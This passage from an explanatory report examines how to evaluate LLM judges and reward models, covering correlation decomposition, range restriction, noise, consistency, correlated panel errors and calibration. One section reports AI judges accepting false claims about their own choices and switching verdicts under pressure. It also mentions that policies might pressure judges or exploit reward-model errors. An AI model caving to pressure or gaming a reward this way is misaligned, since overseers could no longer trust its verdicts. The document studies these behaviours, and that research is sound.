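Correlation can also overstate how well a judge picks the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined an AI judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would consider acceptable. But choosing the answer the judge scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

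To see why, split each score S and each reference label O into the average for its prompt and a remainder:

S = S̄ + s and O = Ō + o

The remainders average zero for every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the prompt averages, and

cov(S, O) = cov(S̄, Ō) + cov(s, o)

Let B be the share of variance between prompts and W the share within them. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

overall correlation = r_between × √(B_S × B_O) + r_within × √(W_S × W_O)

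Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so it contributed 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the overall correlation. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt. With the same agreement across prompts, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of zero would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

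Under the normal model, the share of the possible gain that a judge achieves equals its within-prompt correlation, because perfect selection corresponds to a correlation of 1. This predicts a share of 27% here, fairly close to the actual 21%. The same rule also works fairly well for five judges that Landesberg tested on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
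|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

It fails in two other tests, where judges with within-prompt correlations of 0.29 achieved only about 2% of the gain. One of those tests had just 24 prompts.

Ties account for some of the loss. The judge in the main experiment could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt got identical scores about two-thirds of the time. When neither the judge nor the reference rated the answers as tied, they agreed 68% of the time, or 55% if ties are counted as coin tosses. When Landesberg had the judge choose between two answers directly, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. But in two small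 tests with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Accuracy figures can also be hard to compare because papers may treat ties differently. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests whether AI judges notice errors planted in the work of AI research agents, and counts a tie as a failure. The judge Qwen3-32B scored 0% on 140 reasoning errors. A judge that gave every answer the same score would also get 0% under this rule, but about 50% if ties were broken at random.

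### Where the reference labels came from

Landesberg takes as given the reference labels from an earlier project, apparently *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used the same number of Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers. That project's labels were GPT-5 scores, not human votes. If these are the same labels, the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 describes agreement between AI models, and a judge that matched people better than GPT-5 did would score lower for it.

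The judge's identity is also unclear. Landesberg names it as GPT-5, but the earlier project used the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. In a separate 40-prompt test, GPT-5 achieved 80% of the possible gain by scoring answers one at a time, far more than the 21% in the main experiment. In another test, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main results. The judge in the main experiment was therefore probably GPT-4.1-nano.

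Noise in the labels could exaggerate the difference between the two correlations. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each answer only once, at a setting that makes its output vary. If this noise is independent from answer to answer, it falls mostly within prompts, which account for only 19% of the labels' variance. If half of that 19% were noise, using noise-free labels would raise the within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to 0.38, but the overall correlation only from 0.47 to 0.50. The judge would still be much worse at choosing between answers to the same prompt than you would expect from its overall correlation.

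### Range restriction

A within-prompt correlation also depends on how much the answers vary. Similarly, university entrance exam scores may predict grades poorly among admitted students because that group includes nobody with a low score. Psychologists call this range restriction.

Suppose the correlation between V and R is r among varied answers, and that selection shrinks the standard deviation of R to u times its original value. If the slope relating V to R and the scatter around it stay the same, the part of V's variance that R explains shrinks from r² to u²r², while the unexplained part remains 1 − r². The new correlation is therefore

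u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

In the worked example, the better reward model had a correlation of 0.68 with worth. Under the normal model, the standard deviation of R among the top-scoring tenth of answers is 0.41 times its original value. The correlation falls to 0.36 because these answers are harder for the same reward model to tell apart.

Landesberg shows the effect in reverse. The dataset also contained a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including these answers raised the judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the ordinary answers. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously flawed ones will overstate a reward model's usefulness in the same way, particularly late in training, when most of the policy's answers are good.

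Range restriction by itself reduces the benefit of further selection but can't make selection harmful, because the slope stays positive. A weak correlation among a trained policy's answers therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model.

A developer can reduce the problem by testing on the comparisons that training will depend on. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted the results of reinforcement learning when the test pairs combined a top-ranked answer with a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Taking test answers from the model they were going to optimise didn't consistently help.

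The correlation also depends on how much the reward models in a study vary in quality. The correlation of 0.87 in *RewardBench 2* comes from 113 reward models of very mixed quality. For reward models whose benchmark scores had half that spread, the formula gives 0.66, and a developer choosing among the leading few would face an even narrower range. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data and found that accuracy predicted the resulting policies much less well. They suggest this may be because the reward models were so similar.

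Frick and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench, an earlier and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with how much people liked the trained policies. Range restriction may also have contributed to this result, because the researchers had chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores, but it would only weaken a positive correlation, not reverse it. The reversal could be chance, since a correlation of −0.6 across nine points is not distinguishable from zero. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues raise this possibility because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' models than for their own.

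### Noise can hide a good predictor

Easy prompts and bad answers make a proxy look better than it is, while noisy outcomes make it look worse. Wen and colleagues report two sets of results for the same ten reward models and, as far as their descriptions show, the same kind of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome is 0.61 in one set and 0.48 in the other. If the only difference is that they repeated the training, a single training run is a noisy measure of how well a reward model trains a policy.

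Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out the consequences for a similar decision. A company changes the prompt or model behind an AI product, sees an improvement in an offline test, and wants to know whether users will benefit too. This depends on trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where researchers ask whether a drug's effect on a biomarker predicts its effect on survival. Here, the relevant correlation is between the effects of many past changes on test scores and their effects on users. Good agreement between test scores and user reactions on individual answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for that correlation.

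Both effects are estimated with noise, which lowers their observed squared correlation, R². Spearman's attenuation formula gives the observed R² as the true R² multiplied by both reliabilities. In Schultzberg's example, a true R² of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 give an observed R² of 0.24.

A company can correct for the noise by subtracting the error variances, which it can usually estimate from the size of each experiment. In the example, the observed variance of the test effects is 5, of which 1 is error, and the observed variance of the user effects is 0.18, of which 0.09 is error. The squared covariance is 0.216, and noise doesn't change it if the two errors are unrelated. The squared correlation is therefore 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 before the correction and 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60 after it.

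The same arithmetic applies to reward models. Suppose the true correlation between reward-model accuracy and the trained policies' win rates is 0.75, and the win rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a developer estimates each win rate from 500 human votes, the estimates have a reliability of 0.64, and the observed correlation will be about 0.60. With 2,000 votes per policy, it would be about 0.70.

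Frick and colleagues collected enough votes that noise in them has little effect on the correlation. Their published intervals imply a reliability of about 0.9, so correcting for this noise would raise the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.81. But Frick and colleagues report one trained policy per reward model, and the intervals don't include differences between training runs. Estimating those differences would require training several policies with the same reward model.

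Some correlations are weak even without measurement noise. Schultzberg also analysed 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of online experiments. The relationship between the offline test and the outcome was weak even though both were precisely measured, and the decision rule sent every change to a live test. The correction also can't fix systematic error. If an AI judge is more accurate for the old version of a product than for the new one, it can get the direction of the effect wrong, and a larger test makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

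Relying on a proxy also makes the proxy harder to check. Once a company launches or rejects changes on the offline test alone, it stops learning how users would have responded to them. Schultzberg recommends putting a random sample of these decisions through a full experiment anyway. Similarly, a developer who trains policies only with the most accurate reward models never finds out how policies trained with the others would have performed, and has to judge how well accuracy predicts policy performance from a restricted range of accuracies.

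## AI models as raters

When an AI model does the rating, developers write down what they value in a rubric or a longer specification, and a judge model evaluates each answer against that text. Its verdicts then serve as training labels or rewards, or are used to pick the best of several answers. The chain now runs from V to the text, then to the judge model's interpretation of the text, and then to the trained policy.

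Using an AI model as the rater removes some errors. The model doesn't tire or skim to get through more work, and with random sampling switched off it gives nearly the same verdict each time it judges the same comparison. If one model labels everything, there are also no differences between raters. The new weak point is the written instructions. Human raters follow instructions too, but they also bring their own values, which are part of what developers want to measure. An AI judge has only the instructions and the tendencies it picked up in training, so it relies on those tendencies wherever the instructions are vague.

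Relying on a single judge also has a drawback. In the earlier example, quality, taste and slips had variances of 4, 2 and 4. An AI judge with the same taste variance as a human rater and no slips would correlate with C at √(4/6), or 0.82, compared with 0.63 for one person. But the average of three people's ratings would match that correlation, and adding more people would raise it, because their tastes differ. The AI judge's taste is the same in every label, so a reward model trained on ten thousand of its labels will learn that taste.

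### Consistency over runs, wordings and versions

An AI judge can give almost the same scores every time and still correlate weakly with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340. Random error can't explain these low correlations, because the models' scores and the human average were both almost perfectly reliable, so correcting for attenuation would barely change the results.

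The setting was unusual, however. The nine people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967, far higher than in any preference dataset described earlier. The answers came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the judges were much weaker than the ones developers use today.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a larger test, with hypotheses fixed before data collection. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. The study splits the score variance among essays, judges and repeated runs, as in generalizability theory. The first two correlations below follow from these components.

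| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same judge, two runs | 0.91 |
| Two different judges | 0.72 |
| Judge and human mark | 0.47–0.56 |

Averaging many runs could remove only the error that keeps the 0.91 figure below 1. Much of that error was avoidable, because the random sampling setting caused 38–100% of the variation between runs. The fall from 0.91 to 0.72 reflects differences between judges that persist from run to run. The further fall to about 0.5 could mean that the judges share standards that human markers don't, or that the human marks are noisy. Noise probably explains much of this fall. On English essays with two trained markers, the best judges correlated with one marker at 0.51–0.69, while the two markers correlated with each other at 0.62–0.77.

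These correlations don't measure how severely a judge marks. On a scale of 1,000 points, the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient judge's, yet the two judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human marks. On the English essays, the judges' averages spread over 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained markers' averages differed by about 1%. As with human raters, severity cancels out in comparisons, but it matters when developers pool scores from several judges or set a pass mark.

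All five judge updates that Sunkavalli tested changed how severely the judge scored essays, and four also changed how well it agreed with the human marks. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A developer who updates a judge halfway through training therefore changes the reward. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts in severity at least 86% of the time. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes to the platform may have contributed to the shifts.

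Rubric wording is another source of variation. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but paraphrasing the English rubric changed the order much more (0.56).

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied smaller changes: typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing and models each score as a function of hidden quality. In their version,

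P(score is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

where θ is the quality of the answer, α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones, and β_k is the quality at which a score of at least k becomes more likely than not. Each wording of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but the answers' quality stays the same. The researchers then calculate two measures:

- Prompt consistency is how much the spread of quality among answers with the same score varies from one wording to another. They accept a variation of up to 10%.
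- Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between answers, not uncertainty in the estimates. They accept 0.70 or more.

None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on six of the 14 text criteria and none of the six image criteria. More detailed instructions helped. For the naturalness of dialogue, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's variation from 28% to 1%, although marginal reliability generally improved little.

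The image criteria had the highest marginal reliabilities, from 0.80 to 0.96, but the judges' scores on them had almost no correlation with human ratings. On text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. The prompt-consistency measure can also miss large changes in individual scores. It would show no variation if each wording added different random errors of the same size.

### What a borrowed reliability coefficient measures

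Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that some reliability statistics say very little about the judge. One is KR-20, a coefficient for tests with yes-or-no items. For K items,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

where p is the share of answers that satisfy an item. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the items' variances and the coefficient is 0. It rises as the items move together.

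Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each containing a random selection of the ten facts on a checklist, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which facts were present. It was wrong in 4.72% of its verdicts on the 180 answers with usable output. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored 0.52, so treating that figure as the judge's reliability would make even a perfect judge look poor.

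The close match was partly luck. The judge's errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47 if they had been independent, but they clustered within answers, which made the items look more related and raised KR-20 again.

The choice of answers can change the coefficient far more. In Zhu's simulations, each answer has its own probability of including a fact, drawn evenly from a range of width s around one half. That probability has a variance of s²/12, and a yes-or-no verdict has a variance of 1/4, so two items correlate at s²/3. If the judge flips each verdict with probability e, the correlation shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)². The Spearman-Brown formula for ten items then gives

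KR-20 = 10c / (1 + 9c), with c = (1 − 2e)² · s²/3

With 4.72% errors, the formula gives 0 when all answers have the same probability and 0.68 when s is 0.8, compared with 0.01 and 0.68 in the simulations. It also shows why the error rate can't be calculated from the coefficient alone. A judge with 10% errors on answers with s = 0.6 and a judge with 20% errors on answers with s = 0.8 have the same c, and both get a KR-20 of about 0.45.

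Two other statistics in the paper are easy to mistake for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. For a judge that never errs, one ranges from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark.

Anyone using a reliability statistic should therefore check what varied in the data. Here the answers and checklist items varied, but the judge and its prompt didn't, so the analysis could not assign any variance to the judge. Testing a claim about the judge requires correct labels, several judges, or several wordings of the prompt. Zhu recommends reporting each coefficient next to the same coefficient calculated from the correct labels, along with the spread of the answers. Simple error rates were more useful in this case. They showed that Haiku was too lenient, since it marked 10.4% of missing facts as present but only 0.1% of present facts as missing.

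Zhu also criticises Choi and colleagues for concluding that a model with a marginal reliability below 0.7 is basically unfit to judge. They varied the prompt, but their coefficient still depends on how much the answers differ. Their own results support the criticism. All seven judges had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a reply in a dialogue was understandable. They could answer only yes or no, and if nearly every reply was understandable, even an excellent judge would have had few differences to find.

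### Judges told that they chose the other answer

Wu's human participants mostly failed to notice when a choice had been swapped. Wu also ran a related experiment on fifteen AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1–33.0%.

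The judges had an advantage over people because their first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give their choice without reasons, four judges accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every false claim.

Explicit pressure changed judges' choices much more often than a false report did. In the pressure condition, Wu described the judge's choice correctly but pressed the judge to change it. Among the thirteen judges with clean data, the median rate of switching was 91.4%.

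A judge that labels each pair in a fresh conversation never faces either situation, so these rates don't estimate how many of its labels are wrong. The rates matter more when judges discuss their verdicts, since a consensus may only mean that some judges gave in. A policy might also learn to write answers that pressure the judge.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

Using several models should average out their individual tastes if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it correct, so the judges in the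 study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Several studies apply the earlier formula for shared error to panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families, mainly to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Hossain and colleagues also tested three strong judges from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In the table, a panel's worth is the number of independent judges it is equivalent to, and the limit is the worth of a panel of infinitely many similar judges.

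| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, preferences between answers | 9 | 0.440 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three strong models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The three strong judges were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors overlapped the most. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's study, rewording the prompt barely changed how independent the judges were, and step-by-step reasoning made their errors more alike.

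A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed about a pair of sentences, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Pooling votes can also overstate the certainty of a difference between two systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues resampled, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test with one observation per item did not.

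The formula describes the error in an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Hossain and colleagues mixed six strong models with five weaker ones. This panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. Results on whether a panel beats its best member are mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any single judge. In Kohli's preference test, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Identifying the best judge, however, requires trusted labels.

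Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0–5.8 independent raters on the sentence tasks, about twice the figure for the AI panel. That comparison favours people because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people from the same pool, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error. Mixing people with AI models may help. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that combining human and AI scores of Chinese-language essays improved reliability. The study had only 30 students, and higher reliability doesn't guarantee higher validity.

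*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) used a better outside standard for checking model ratings. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons using rubrics designed for trained observers. The researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings and with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' didn't match the learning estimates correspondingly better, so part of the problem may lie in the rubrics. Counting only unanimous verdicts often made the match with learning worse.

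Developers can't easily fix this by switching models or prompts. In Hardy and Kim's analysis, the choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation in error, and the choice of prompt for 2%. However, the estimates of learning are noisy, and the experts watched videos of the lessons while the models read transcript excerpts.

### Calibrating a judge on imperfect human labels

Trusted labels can show how often a judge errs, and a developer can then correct for those errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a method from medical screening. Let t be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate q is

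q = s·t + f·(1 − t), so t = (q − f) / (s − f)

For example, Haiku accepted 99.9% of the facts that were present and 10.4% of those that were missing. If it accepted 60% of the facts in a new batch of similar answers, the best estimate would be that 55% were present.

This correction assumes that the labels used to find s and f are right. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that human raters accept 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, and that an AI judge accepts 95% and 10%. Measured against the human labels, the judge will appear to accept 80% of correct answers and 19% of wrong ones, because this comparison counts human mistakes as the judge's.

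If the human error rates are known, the developer can undo this. Let x be the share of all answers that are correct and that the judge accepts, and y the share that are wrong and that it accepts. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the human ones,

share that both accept = 0.90·x + 0.20·y

share that only the judge accepts = 0.10·x + 0.80·y

In the example, these shares are 43.75% and 8.75%. Solving the equations gives x = 0.475 and y = 0.05. Dividing each by one half recovers the judge's true rates of 95% and 10%.

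Shared errors make the corrected judge look better than it is. If people and the judge are both swayed by a confident tone, the judge will tend to accept the same wrong answers that people accept. Suppose 40% of the judge's false acceptances are on answers that people also wrongly accept, instead of the 20% expected by chance. The equations then give rates of 98% and 7%, which look plausible.

The human error rates must also be estimated, for example from a sample that experts have checked with more time and better sources. Choi, Kuai and colleagues note that without such a sample, or repeated labels and further assumptions, a single human label per answer generally isn't enough to determine the true share of correct answers. The method also needs answers that are right or wrong, so it suits factual criteria better than matters of taste.

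Calibration can take more human labels than it saves. Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested 56 pairings of one model answering difficult multiple-choice questions and another judging the answers. Only six pairings would need fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to have people check a random sample of answers, even under ideal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would take about four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been 81% accurate without detecting any mistakes.
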